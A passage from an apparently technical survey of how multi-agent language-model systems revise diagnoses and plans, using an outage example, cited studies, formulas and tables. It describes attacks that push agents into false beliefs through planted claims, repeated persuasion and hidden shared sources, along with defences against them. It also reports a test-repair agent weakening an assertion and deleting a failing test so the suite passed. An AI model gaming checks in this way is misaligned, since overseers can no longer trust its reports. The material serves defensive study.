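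A weaker clue could be worth nothing. A pattern only 1.2 times as likely under a network fault would raise the probability to 0.61, still below the threshold, so the orchestrator would keep the diagnosis whether or not the pattern appeared. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a matching rule for an agent deciding whether to measure the damage to its plan. Measuring has value only if the damage could fall on either side of the point where the best response changes.

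### Who should hold the probabilities?

These calculations require a component that stores the probabilities and updates them consistently. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that language models are poorly suited to this job and propose giving it to the orchestrator. A model's next-word probabilities differ from the probability that a diagnosis is right, because a model can assign high probability to its wording even when the cause is uncertain. Models also often violate the rules of Bayesian updating. Under the proposal, the agents would still write ordinary messages, and a separate program would do the arithmetic.

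For each hypothesis h, the program would calculate:

new belief in h ∝ old belief in h × P(message | h)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. P(message | h) is the probability that this agent would send this message if h were true. The exponent α sets how much weight the message gets. The message counts in full when α is 1, while an α of 0.5 replaces P(message | h) with its square root. If the two network logs come from sensors that share some of their equipment, an α of 0.5 for the second log would bring the network's probability to about 0.645, just short of the threshold.

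Under this rule, an agent's confidence matters only as far as past results support it. If an agent blames the network in every outage, its message is equally likely under both hypotheses and leaves the odds unchanged, however certain the agent sounds. Papamarkou and colleagues sketch the scheme for a similar outage, which could be caused by a memory leak, a race condition or a change in an external service. After each message, the orchestrator decides whether to ask another agent, run a diagnostic tool or call a human operator.

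The probabilities of the messages are hard to estimate. Suppose the factor of 3 for the first log comes from the investigator's record, which shows that it reported such a pattern in 6 of 10 past network faults and 2 of 10 past database faults. If it had reported the pattern in one more database fault, the factor would be 2. The two logs together would then raise the probability of a network fault to only 0.63, and the orchestrator would not switch. Few teams have a long list of outages with confirmed causes, and a new model may make the old record misleading.

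Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their scheme may just move the problem of uncertainty into a difficult modelling step. They would learn the probabilities from past tasks, correct them as results come in, and give less weight to doubtful sources. This is sensible, but it requires records of past tasks, which many teams lack.

Correlated errors are even harder to handle. The proposal is to give less weight to agents built on the same model, but the right discount depends on how often they fail together, which takes even more data to estimate. Papamarkou and colleagues list this as an open research problem. They also accept that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence yet that such tasks need an explicit Bayesian layer.

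For the outage team, rough factors with cautious discounts would probably be more useful than factors that look precise. Even a rough calculation would require the orchestrator to record which sensor each log came from, and that record alone would prevent the mistaken switch in the example.

### Allowing only checkable evidence to change a belief

If any message can trigger a revision, anyone who can get a message into the pipeline can cause one. In earlier experiments with planted falsehoods, agents readily accepted claims presented as company policy. An attacker could use such a claim to overturn a correct diagnosis, and an honest agent could overturn one by sounding more certain than its evidence allows.

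*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes fixing in advance what kind of evidence can change a belief. A contract lists triggers in order of priority and gives the exact change in belief each one permits. A program called a router stores the beliefs. When messages arrive, the router looks for evidence it can check, such as a signed tool result or a passage from an approved source, and discards anything that fails the check. If the remaining evidence satisfies a trigger, the router makes the permitted change and records the evidence that justified it.

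If no trigger applies, the router uses a fallback rule that cannot change which hypothesis is ahead. In the main version, the fallback moves every belief a little towards an even split. With a setting of 10%, an unsupported message that "everyone agrees it's the network" would lower belief in the database hypothesis from 0.70 to 0.68. That hypothesis would stay ahead however many such messages arrived.

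Repeated messages could still make the diagnosis easier to overturn. After ten of them, belief in the database would be at 0.57, and the first network log alone would raise belief in the network to 0.69. That would be enough to trigger a switch that the same log would not have justified before the messages. The contract allows a setting of 0%, which prevents this by leaving beliefs unchanged when there is no evidence.

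The contract guarantees that a new leading hypothesis has recorded evidence behind it, but not that the evidence is true or that the router has interpreted it correctly. Alqithami's experiments show how much depends on both.

One test used 3,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered alone and again after seeing other agents' answers. Accuracy was 72.4% alone and 69.8% after discussion and reflection. The contract required checkable evidence for a revision, and the messages contained none, so it restored every original answer and accuracy returned to 72.4%. This undid 327 changes from right to wrong, but also 249 from wrong to right. A good argument can correct an error without adding a new fact, but a strict contract still rejects it.

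In a second test, which allowed evidence, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B judged whether scientific papers supported each of 200 claims, contradicted it, or provided too little evidence to tell. In some conditions it also read messages from a supposed majority arguing for a different answer.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 49.0% |
| The claim and majority messages | 23.5% |
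| The claim and passages from papers | 61.5% |
| The claim, passages and majority messages | 33.5% |
| The same, with a contract controlling changes | 53.0% |

The contract prevented most of the damage from the messages, but the result was only 4 points better than answering from the claim alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with those first answers, it let through 20 corrections and 12 new errors, a fix rate of about 20% and a break rate of about 12%. The weak point was the checker, another language model that decided whether a passage supported a claim. Its verdicts were right only half the time. The outage team would have a similar problem if its router could confirm that a log was genuine but often misread what the log implied about the cause.

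Requiring more pieces of evidence before a revision can prevent justified changes, and it doesn't help when the pieces share the same error. One simulation used 25 simple numerical agents and five pieces of evidence, each with a 20% chance of pointing the wrong way. Contracts that required one or three agreeing pieces both reached 91.5% accuracy, the same as a plain evidence rule with no contract. Requiring all five reduced accuracy to 51.1%, because agents often failed to make a justified change. When all five pieces were right or wrong together, accuracy was about 84% whatever number the contract required, because a shared error made every piece agree on the wrong answer.

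### Tracing evidence to its source

A second proposal tries to catch such copies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe EB-MAS, short for Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System, which divides each revision into three stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads the incoming message and writes down the claim, the evidence for it and the suggested change in belief.
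2. **Verify.** The system checks who sent the message and when, then traces each piece of evidence to its origin. Two reports that lead back to one sensor count as one source. The system also looks for signs of pressure, such as urgency, appeals to authority or repetition without new support.
3. **Commit.** The system accepts the change, reduces its size, holds it for further checks or rejects it. While it holds a change, no agent can act on it or pass it on.

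The largest change it permits is:

η × evidence quality × (1 − uncertainty) × (1 − pressure)

The designer sets the scale η, and the other quantities range from 0 to 1. If η is 1 and uncertainty is 0.3, a network log with a quality of 0.8 and a pressure score of 0.1 can lower belief in the database fault by up to 0.50. That limit would allow the full drop from 0.70 to 0.44 that the first log justifies. An urgent message with a quality of 0.4 and a pressure score of 0.7 could lower belief by only about 0.08, from 0.70 to 0.62.

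This formula allows smaller changes when the system is more uncertain about a claim, which is questionable because under Bayes' rule the same evidence moves an undecided belief further than a nearly certain one. The limit may make an unsettled diagnosis harder to manipulate, but it also slows correction.

An attacker can get around a limit on the size of each change by making many small ones. To prevent this, EB-MAS keeps a history of changes and compares the total change with all the evidence so far. Li and colleagues tested EB-MAS with GPT-4o-mini over four rounds of messages. The attacks included several reports from one hidden source, repeated persuasion, and a trusted source whose claims gradually shifted. Without protection, the agent accepted harmful changes in 74 of 240 cases. A list of approved sources reduced this to 24, and full EB-MAS reduced it to 0. EB-MAS also let through all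 219 legitimate changes the agent had approved.

When Li and colleagues removed the checks for shared sources and accumulated changes, the number of harmful changes returned to 74. Those checks provided all the protection in this test, which is less surprising given that the attacks targeted exactly these two weaknesses. The records of where evidence came from were also accurate. The tests did not include an attacker who could forge those records, which would be much harder to defend against.

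In a separate test on deceptive requests that involved images, the stricter checker also blocked more harmless cases. A language model alone let through unsafe responses in 3.7% of cases but blocked 25% of harmless ones, while EB-MAS let through 8.2% and blocked 2.5%. An outage team faces a similar tradeoff, because checks strict enough to stop nearly every false alarm may also hold back the log that would correct the diagnosis.

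Neither system fully protects against one-sided evidence. An investigator that believes the database is at fault will search the database logs, and everything it finds there may be genuine. Alqithami points out that messages can influence which searches agents run, and suggests contracts that require a search for counter-evidence, though the experiments did not test this. Such a contract could require the outage team to run at least one network test before any agent treats the database fault as established.

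### How often should an agent reconsider?

All these checks take time, so an agent also needs a policy for when to run them. Researchers studied this question long before language models, in work on agents that commit to a plan and must decide when to reconsider it. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. It tested them on a simulated grid and varied how fast targets appeared and disappeared.

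Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. As the world changed faster, bold agents increasingly pursued targets that had disappeared, and cautious agents did better. The results also depended on how much the agents could observe and how reliably their actions worked.

The comparison only partly applies to an outage. The grid itself changed, whereas the cause of an outage often stays the same while the team's evidence changes. How often the orchestrator should review its diagnosis therefore depends on how fast useful evidence arrives. In the first few minutes, when new alerts and logs come in constantly, it should be cautious and review the diagnosis often. During a twenty-minute restore with no new readings, it has little reason to do so.

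With language models, each review can also make a correct diagnosis wrong, a problem the grid agents did not have. If each review did this to 2% of correct diagnoses and no later review restored them, about 18% of the initially correct diagnoses would be wrong after ten reviews.

Later researchers in this tradition described the ideal agent as one that reconsiders exactly when doing so would change its mind. An agent cannot know this without reconsidering, so it needs a signal that takes less computation to check. A timer is a poor signal for diagnosis because it runs at the same rate whether or not anything has happened. The orchestrator would do better to review the diagnosis when a new, independent result arrives that could push the network past 0.65, and to use timed reviews only to catch evidence that the other triggers missed.

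## Should the system repair the plan, replace it or give up?

By the time the second network log changes the diagnosis, the outage team has carried out part of its plan for fixing the database. The orchestrator can now repair the plan by changing the steps that no longer make sense and keeping the rest. It can also replan, writing a new plan from the current situation without trying to keep any of the old one. Or it can abandon the goal, which in an outage would usually mean handing the problem to an engineer.

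### Why changing a plan has a cost

A language model can write a new plan in seconds, but replacing the old plan can waste what people and other agents have already done based on it, even if the new one is slightly better on paper. An engineer may have approved the switch to the standby database, the reporter may have told customers that orders will resume at nine, and the investigator may be halfway through checking the standby's data. The engineer also has to read and approve the new plan.

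*Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) defines plan stability as how closely a new plan resembles the one it replaces, and argues that stability is valuable in itself. In its comparison of two programs, the one that adapted an existing plan kept more of that plan than the one that planned from scratch, and could also take less computation. According to Tewari, adapting changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions in one set of tests, while planning from scratch changed 66.0%. These were conventional planning programs that worked from formal descriptions of a problem, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a language model would change.

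If nobody relies on a plan, changing it may do no harm. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans with human reference plans. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched the human plan fell from 79.6% to 65.0% after one round of replanning. Yet the agents completed more tasks, probably because they had explored the websites before writing the second plan.

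### How far one broken step reaches

When a step breaks, how much of the plan needs attention depends on how the steps are connected. Under Tewari's theory of plan commitment, published in November 2026, a step is damaged if it broke or if it depends, directly or indirectly, on the broken step. An orchestrator can find the damaged steps by following the same kind of dependency links it uses to withdraw a belief.

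If every step is equally likely to break, the expected number of steps to recheck after one failure is:

1 + R / n

Here n is the number of steps in the plan, and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other. In a single chain of ten steps, the first step has nine others depending on it, the second has eight, and so on down to zero. R is 45, so one failure means rechecking 5.5 steps on average, the maximum for any ten-step plan. If the same ten steps form two separate chains of five, each chain has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pairs, so R is 20 and the average falls to 3. If all ten steps are independent, the average is 1.

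The formula describes a worst case, because the later steps may need no change if the repair agent can replace a broken step with another that has the same effect. It also averages over all the steps, but a diagnosis usually comes first. If all ten steps form one chain and the first depends on the database diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis damages all ten. The orchestrator can limit this by keeping work that doesn't need a diagnosis, such as collecting logs, in a separate branch of the plan.

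### Choosing between the three

Tewari calls the damaged share of the plan its effective depth, d, and gives each response a payoff:

repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · D_R(d)

replan: V − c_P − σ · D_P

abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan that is still possible. Δ(d) is the quality lost by patching the old plan instead of finding that best plan, and c_R(d) and c_P are the costs of working out the repair and the new plan. D_R(d) and D_P measure how much the repair and the new plan each change the old plan, counted as the number of actions that appear in only one of the two versions. The stability price, σ, is the cost that each such action imposes on everyone who relied on the old plan. W is the value of abandoning the goal and taking the alternative. The time the team has already spent on the database is not included, because no response can recover it.

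Some invented numbers show how the payoffs interact. Let V be 40 and handing over to an engineer be worth 30. Writing a new plan subtracts 3 from the payoff, and the new plan differs from the old one by 8 actions. A repair subtracts 8d for lost quality and 6d for working it out, and it changes 5d actions. For d, the table uses the average damage from the ten-step examples, which is 0.3 of the plan for two chains and 0.55 for one.

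| Stability price | Repair, two chains | Repair, one chain | Replan | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 | 32.3 | 37.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

If nobody relies on the plan, replacing it is best in both cases. At a penalty of 0.5, the orchestrator should repair the two-chain plan and replace the single chain. At a penalty of 1, it should still repair the two-chain plan, but for the single chain, handing over now is better than repairing or replacing it.

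Repair gets worse as the damage gets deeper, while the value of a new plan stays the same, so the better choice switches from repair to replanning at no more than one threshold. With a replanning penalty of 0.5 in this example, the threshold is 0.42. The orchestrator should therefore replan if any of the first six steps of the single chain breaks, and repair if one of the last four does. With two chains, it should replan only if the first step of a chain breaks. If the penalty is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every depth, though abandoning the goal may be better than both.

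The stability penalty σ matters more as the cost of replanning falls. If new plans were free and σ were zero, the threshold would fall to zero and an agent would replan after every disturbance. Each new plan would be best by the agent's own measure, but the engineer would have to keep approving new versions. Tewari therefore recommends penalizing the agent for every action it changes. This is sensible for a team, but the designer has to set the penalty, and the theory does not provide a value for an engineer's lost half hour.

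### Patches that accumulate

A plan may need several revisions during one outage. In Tewari's model, each repair adds to the plan's "patch debt", which makes the plan more expensive to carry out until replanning clears the debt.

Suppose making a new plan takes 5 more units of work than patching the current one again, and each patch adds 0.5 units of extra work in each of the four remaining hours, or 2 units in total. At the second revision, another patch would bring the extra work to 4 units, which is less than 5, so patching is still better. At the third, the total would reach 6, so the team should replan. This simple version ignores later disruptions.

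If the harm from the debt levels off before it outweighs the benefit of patching, the team may be right to keep patching indefinitely. In the model, repairs only add debt, although a careful repair can simplify a plan. Because every revision uses resources, the best policy is to leave small faults alone for a while, a form of hysteresis covered in the next section.

Repeated repairs can also spoil a plan that was already right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops in which both the checker and the repairer make mistakes. On a stress test with school mathematics problems, they compared five fixed rounds of repair with a stopping rule. With the rule, the loop ran 0.72 rounds on average, and final answers were valid 60.6 percentage points more often than with five rounds.

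### When always replanning is right

Many agent systems replan after every failure. Tewari shows that this can be the best policy if the damage is predictably deep and a new plan is worth more than giving up. In that case, measuring the damage is wasted effort.

In the example with a stability price of 0.5, suppose the damage is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7 of the plan. If the orchestrator doesn't measure the damage, it should replan, which is worth 33. If it measures first, it can repair the shallow damage, which is worth 36.7, and replan after the deep damage, which is worth 33. The average is 34.85, so measuring is worth up to 1.85 units. If the damage is instead either 0.5 or 0.9, replanning is best in both cases and measuring is worth nothing.

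These results all follow from stated assumptions, such as that repair takes more resources and works less well as damage deepens. Tewari ran about 1.6 million numerical evaluations of the basic model, along with checks of the other results, and found no violations of the proved claims. These checks are good evidence that the mathematics is consistent, but they don't show that real agents meet the assumptions, and Tewari ran no experiments with agents. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments Tewari may hold.

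### A test on broken travel plans

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the options on travel itineraries that a customer had already accepted. In 500 cases, one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. No valid itinerary remained in 125 of these, so the correct response was to report that none existed. In another 200 cases, two or three bookings failed at once, but a valid itinerary always remained.

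They tested three methods:

- **Full replanning.** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a conventional solver builds a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair.** A conventional program treats the trip as a tree of tasks and subtasks, and replaces the part of the tree that contains the failed booking. It uses no language model.
- **Local editing.** A language model adds, removes or replaces individual items in the itinerary.

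| Method and language model | Success, one disruption | Success, several disruptions | Plan preserved, one disruption | Plan preserved, several disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 57% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 85.5% | 65% | 57% |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 84.0% | 65% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair, none | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 87% |
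| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% | 86% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 75.5% | 92% | 87% |
| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 67.0% | 92% | 86% |

With one disruption, hierarchical repair and replanning with Gemini were effectively tied, at 484 and 485 successes out of 500. But replanning changed an average of 6.6 items per successful repair, compared with 1.0 for hierarchical repair. A traveller who had told friends which hotel to meet at would have good reason to prefer hierarchical repair.

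With several disruptions, replanning with Gemini overtook hierarchical repair, solving 186 cases to repair's 178, but replanning with either of the other two language models still solved fewer than repair. Gemini's lead is uncertain. Both methods solved 167 cases, only replanning solved another 19, and only repair solved another 11. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

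Tewari says these results match the theory because replanning did better than repair only when the damage was deep and the replanner was strong. But Tewari placed the cases on the theory's map by hand and did not fit any of the theory's parameters to the data.

The solver kept less of the old itinerary partly because it had no instruction to stay close to it. A solver with that instruction might have kept much more. Hierarchical repair needs a formal tree of tasks, which few outage teams have. Local editing is closer to how a language-model agent would patch a written plan. It preserved about as much of the itinerary as hierarchical repair but failed more often, especially when there were several disruptions.

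### Starting small and widening

An orchestrator can decide how much of a plan to revise as it goes. The hierarchical program first changes a small part of the plan, and if that doesn't work, it moves up the tree and replaces a larger part. This took a median of 2.3 seconds on the 200 cases with several disruptions, although 12 of them reached the 300-second limit.

The results also suggest trying repair first and replanning if it fails. Between them, hierarchical repair and replanning with Gemini solved 197 of the 200 cases. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the two in sequence, and the sequence would solve that many only if the system could tell when a repair had failed. A time limit would catch repairs that run too long, but detecting an invalid plan would need a separate check.

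*CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of agents in factories and supply chains. When a machine breaks down or a supplier drops out, the affected agent first asks a few suitable neighbours for help. It checks whether their offers meet the need and whether the new plan stays within set limits on change and risk. If either check fails, it asks a wider group. No agent commits to its offer until both checks pass.

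In simulated factories, this took less time and fewer messages than replanning centrally. The agents solved optimisation problems and did not use language models. Bi did not compare the method with a fixed small group, or with a group that widens on a schedule without checks, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed. In an outage, the system would first ask the repair agent to revise its own steps, and would involve the reporter only if the revision changed something customers had already been told.

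### Knowing when to stop

Giving up is sometimes the best response, but agents often do it badly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sets out how an agent should give up when a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no other way to reach the goal. The agent should report the failure and state that it cannot finish. It can also hand over partial work if it labels the parts that nobody could verify, but it should not work around the failure and present the result as complete.

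*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks that needed a fixed chain of tools, one of which had permanently stopped working and returned a clear error. The right response was to stop and explain. With a standard prompt, the models succeeded in only 1% to 9% of cases. Success was much higher when a task offered a route around the broken tool. GLM-5.1's success rate, for example, rose from 3% to 67%.

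Part of the problem was the prompt, which told the models to complete every part of the task and never mentioned stopping. A second prompt told them to stop and report any step that no tool could complete. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 1% to 27%. An orchestrator should therefore give its agents explicit permission to stop, but it also needs its own limit on time or attempts, because the model still failed in most cases.

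The travel test shows why a success rate should include impossible trips. In the runs with DeepSeek, replanning fixed 338 of the 375 solvable trips but recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible ones. Local editing with the same model fixed only 318 solvable trips but recognised all 125 impossible ones, so its overall score was higher.

### Should the network diagnosis restart every agent?

Suppose the outage team's plan has ten steps left. Five form a chain that moves the shop to the standby database: stop new orders from reaching the old database, copy the latest orders, switch over, check the data and reopen the checkout. The other five, such as collecting logs and sending customers a neutral notice, don't depend on the diagnosis. If the orchestrator then attributes the outage to the network, the first five steps no longer serve a purpose, so half the plan is damaged.

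With the earlier numbers and a stability penalty of 0.5, the damage of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.42, so the orchestrator should write a new plan. That penalty might be realistic ten minutes into the outage, when few people have acted on the old plan. An hour later, engineers may have approved the other five steps and customer support may be working from them. If the penalty is then 1, repairing the plan is worth 30.5, handing over to an engineer is worth 30 and replanning is worth 29. The orchestrator should replace the five database steps and leave the others alone, though the margin is small enough that handing over would also be reasonable.

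Neither choice requires restarting every agent. Clearing all their contexts would discard the observations that support the new diagnosis, namely the dropped connections and the normal local queries. The orchestrator should keep those observations and restart only the agents whose work depended on the database theory. A fresh context may make those agents more likely to drop the old diagnosis. Restarting all four makes sense if nearly all of their work rests on the wrong diagnosis, few people have relied on the plan, and the orchestrator has saved the observations elsewhere.

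A smaller correction to the diagnosis wouldn't even justify a new plan. If the database is still at fault, but because of a full disk rather than a crash, the repair agent may need to change only one or two steps. A plan to move the shop to a second data centre with its own database and network may work under either diagnosis.

If the fault is in an outside network provider's equipment, the team may have no tool to fix it. The orchestrator should then tell an engineer what the team found and what it could not check. If the repair agent has already stopped new orders from reaching the old database, the orchestrator should report that too, because even after the provider repairs the network, the shop will stay closed until someone reverses that step.

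## How can agents be kept from revising back and forth?

A team that can reopen its diagnosis and rewrite its plan can do both too often. Suppose the orchestrator blames the database, reads a network log and blames the network, then reads a database log and blames the database again. Each change may be reasonable given the latest log, but the repair agent keeps abandoning repairs, so the shop stays closed.

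Revision can also fail to settle when an agent returns the same output after every request for changes, drifts from the task in small steps, or keeps making repairs that bring it no closer to a solution. These failures have different causes, so a rule that stops one may have no effect on another or may make it worse.

| Failure | Example in the outage | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | The orchestrator blames the database, then the network, then the database again | Two options are nearly equal, and the orchestrator compares them after every message |
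| Fixed output | The repair agent submits the same failed command three times | The model does not turn feedback into a change, or it copies old drafts in its context |
| Drift | After ten rewrites, a report on the cause has become a proposal for a new database | Each agent sees only the last version and a vague request to improve it |
| Endless repair | Every fix changes something, but orders stay down | The feedback signals failure but gives no direction, or the fault is outside the agent's reach |

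### Near-ties and constant reconsideration

Even a rounding error can make a simulated robot alternate between two plans. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot that has two equally long routes to a goal and plans again at every step. A tiny change in estimated cost changes which route looks shorter, so the first move in its plan switches between right and up even though nothing around it has changed.

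A loop can arise even without noise. In another of Howard's examples, a robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest danger score. From square A, which scores 0.1, the best neighbour is B, which scores 0.3. B's neighbours are A and two squares that score 0.4, so the robot moves back and forth between A and B forever. Adding a penalty of more than 0.3 for undoing the last move would send it from B to one of the other two squares.

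There is less evidence that language models alternate in this way. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a small model rewrite one sentence about music 50 times. The sentence's meaning soon settled when the model was told to make it more fluent, but kept wandering when the model was told to summarise and then negate it. Neither instruction produced the oscillating pattern that Tacheny also defined. The experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, but it suggests that an orchestrator's wording matters. Repeated requests to refine a diagnosis may only improve its phrasing, while repeated requests to argue against it may keep it from ever settling.

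### Getting stuck despite exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out poor feedback as a reason for an agent to make no progress by giving models feedback that was always correct and complete. They asked 19 models to write texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count or certain words in certain positions. A program checked each draft and listed every violation, for example that the text was 12 words too long and lacked a required name. Each model could revise up to eight times.

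Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all the models, 12,170 runs failed. Of these, 6,761 ended with three identical drafts in a row, about five times as many as the 1,305 that ended in a repeating cycle of two to four drafts.

Some models did not edit the draft in response to feedback. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty, its median change in length was zero. Other models did much better with the same drafts. Llama 3.1 8B eventually succeeded with 84.6% of the first drafts written by Qwen3 14B, while Qwen3 14B itself succeeded with 15.8%. Handing a stuck draft to a different model may therefore work better than repeating the request, although this comparison used first drafts, not drafts that were already stuck.

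Runs with more repetition were also less likely to recover. Among exact-length tasks still unfinished after four revisions, the odds of later success for a run made up entirely of repeats were 0.047 times the odds for a run with none, after adjusting for differences such as the model and the remaining error. If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of recovering, one with only repeats would have a chance of about 4.5%. This is an association, and repetition may be a symptom of whatever made the run fail.

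Agents may revise back and forth because old drafts stay in the context, where a model can copy them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from runs that had started to repeat, keeping the task, the current draft and its list of violations. On exact-length tasks, GLM-4 9B then produced a new draft at the next step 49 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose only from 3.3% to 8.3%. Llama 3.1 8B produced new drafts 42 points more often, and its success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.7%, a gain barely large enough to suggest more than chance.

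On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely. If a model repeats itself at its first revision, deleting the history recreates the prompt that produced the repeated draft. In 199 of 209 such cases, the model gave the same reply again. The outage team could make this mistake by restarting a stuck investigator with its original message, "The database is down. Find out why." A fresh context is more likely to help if it includes new information, such as the finding that local queries run at normal speed.

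### Drifting away from the task

Removing too much history can create a different problem. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise their work over 12 turns. Each new prompt contained only the model's last output and an instruction, so it no longer included the original task. The study used 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and hard mathematics.

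One study describes a pattern of convergence, drift and collapse, in which a model settles on a plausible answer, moves away from it, then produces unhelpful output. In programming, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90% of the problems on the first turn with one of the prompts, but the stronger models' success rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. When Claude was asked only vaguely for improvements, its code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Losing the task description probably explains part of the decline, since code can become more elaborate while no longer doing what the task required.

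When revising scientific ideas, Llama 3.1 8B increasingly repeated its own phrases, even as its answers grew longer. Claude moved far from its first idea when the prompt asked for novelty, as intended, but a diagnosis that moved as far from the original alerts would be useless. Including those alerts and the original question in every revision request would probably reduce drift, but Javaji and colleagues did not test this.

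In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy tended to rise over the turns. Llama's accuracy, averaged over the prompts, rose from 6.9% on the first turn to 40.5% on the last, and most of the new correct solutions across the models appeared in turns 8 to 12. Asking Llama to explain each step in more detail worked best, bringing its accuracy to about 82%. Stopping every task after three turns would have prevented much of the damage to the code, but would also have lost many of the correct solutions in mathematics. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

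### Repairs that make no progress

In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) analysed 300 reports from a team of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a company's web application. When a test failed, a repair agent changed it and ran it again. The tests fell into ten families, each covering a different kind of scenario. In seven of the ten, the process ended with all the remaining tests passing.

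One of those three families produced 113 reports but no runnable tests. The planning agent kept writing plausible scenarios, but the coding agent kept returning text that the software could not extract any code from. No check between the two agents stopped the process. The other two families had no recorded retries, so the evidence for endless repair comes mainly from this one.

Two of the seven apparent successes were also doubtful. In one family, the repair agent replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that almost any value would pass. In another, it deleted the failing test. Without these two, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%. The agent received a signal that a test had failed, but had no reliable description of what the test was meant to protect, so it could clear the signal by weakening the test instead of fixing the problem. The outage team could likewise end its loop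 by silencing the alert for failed orders. An agent that makes repairs should not be able to change the check that determines whether they worked.

Lee recommends calling in a person after six or seven retries. No successful family needed more than seven, and only the one that needed seven lost a test. A limit of six would have kept every repair that left the tests intact, but a limit based on ten families may not suit other systems. Checking the coding agent's output before passing it on would have caught the 113 empty reports much sooner.

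### A margin for changing the diagnosis

Hysteresis addresses alternation by requiring more evidence to change the current choice than to keep it. Under the costs used earlier, the outage team should switch diagnoses only when the alternative has a probability above 0.65. If the team currently blames the database, it switches to the network when the network's probability rises above 0.65, and switches back only when that probability falls below 0.35. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it keeps its current diagnosis.

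The table compares this rule with one that always chooses the more likely cause, for a team that receives five independent pieces of evidence supporting different causes.

| New evidence | Odds of a network fault | Probability of a network fault | Diagnosis without a margin | Diagnosis with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.43 | 0.30 | Database | Database |
| Dropped connections | Multiplied by 3 | 0.56 | Network | Database |
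| Slow local queries | Divided by 2 | 0.39 | Database | Database |
| Repeated packets | Multiplied by 2 | 0.56 | Network | Database |
| Long waits for the disk | Divided by 2 | 0.39 | Database | Database |
| Failed network test | Multiplied by 4 | 0.72 | Network | Network |

After the first four pieces of evidence, the team without a margin has switched four times and the team with a margin has not switched. The failed network test then leads both teams to blame the network. At 3 units per switch, the first four switches total 12 units, more than the 10 units the shop loses by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

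The margin prevents weak evidence from reversing a recent switch. To move the network's probability from 0.65 back to 0.35, new evidence must change the odds by a factor of (0.65 / 0.35)², or about 3.4. Without a margin, a probability near 0.5 can cross the threshold on almost no evidence. Strong evidence that keeps changing direction can still cause repeated switches.

If the network was at fault all along, the margin delayed a correct revision, because the team without a margin first blamed the network after the dropped connections, while the team with one waited for the failed test. Any rule that prevents oscillation by blocking mistaken revisions will also delay some correct ones. A margin can also make an agent that is stuck on an answer even less likely to change it.

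The diagnosis also depends on which cause the team blamed first. At a probability of 0.56, a team that first blamed the database and a team that first blamed the network would both keep their original diagnosis. This is another reason to pass on the probability along with the diagnosis.

The 0.65 threshold is calculated as if each decision were the last. If another useful result is about to arrive, waiting can be better even above the threshold, just as reading another log was sometimes worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Suppose the probability of a network fault is 0.70, and the team is about to run a test that comes back positive in 80% of database faults and 20% of network faults. Switching immediately has an expected loss of 6 units, even if the team can switch back later. Waiting for the test has an expected loss of about 3.9 units, plus any loss from the delay.

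Howard suggests that robots carry out a few steps before planning again and smooth their estimates over time so that brief fluctuations have less effect. Like the advice to leave small faults in a plan alone for a while, these measures give up some speed to reduce reversals.

A margin works only if reopening the diagnosis also requires new, independent evidence. If the set of evidence is fixed, the team can reopen the diagnosis at most once per item. But an investigator can always run another search, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the process will end. The rule also blocks corrections that come from reconsidering the same facts, as the belief revision contracts described earlier did.

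### Stopping after enough rounds

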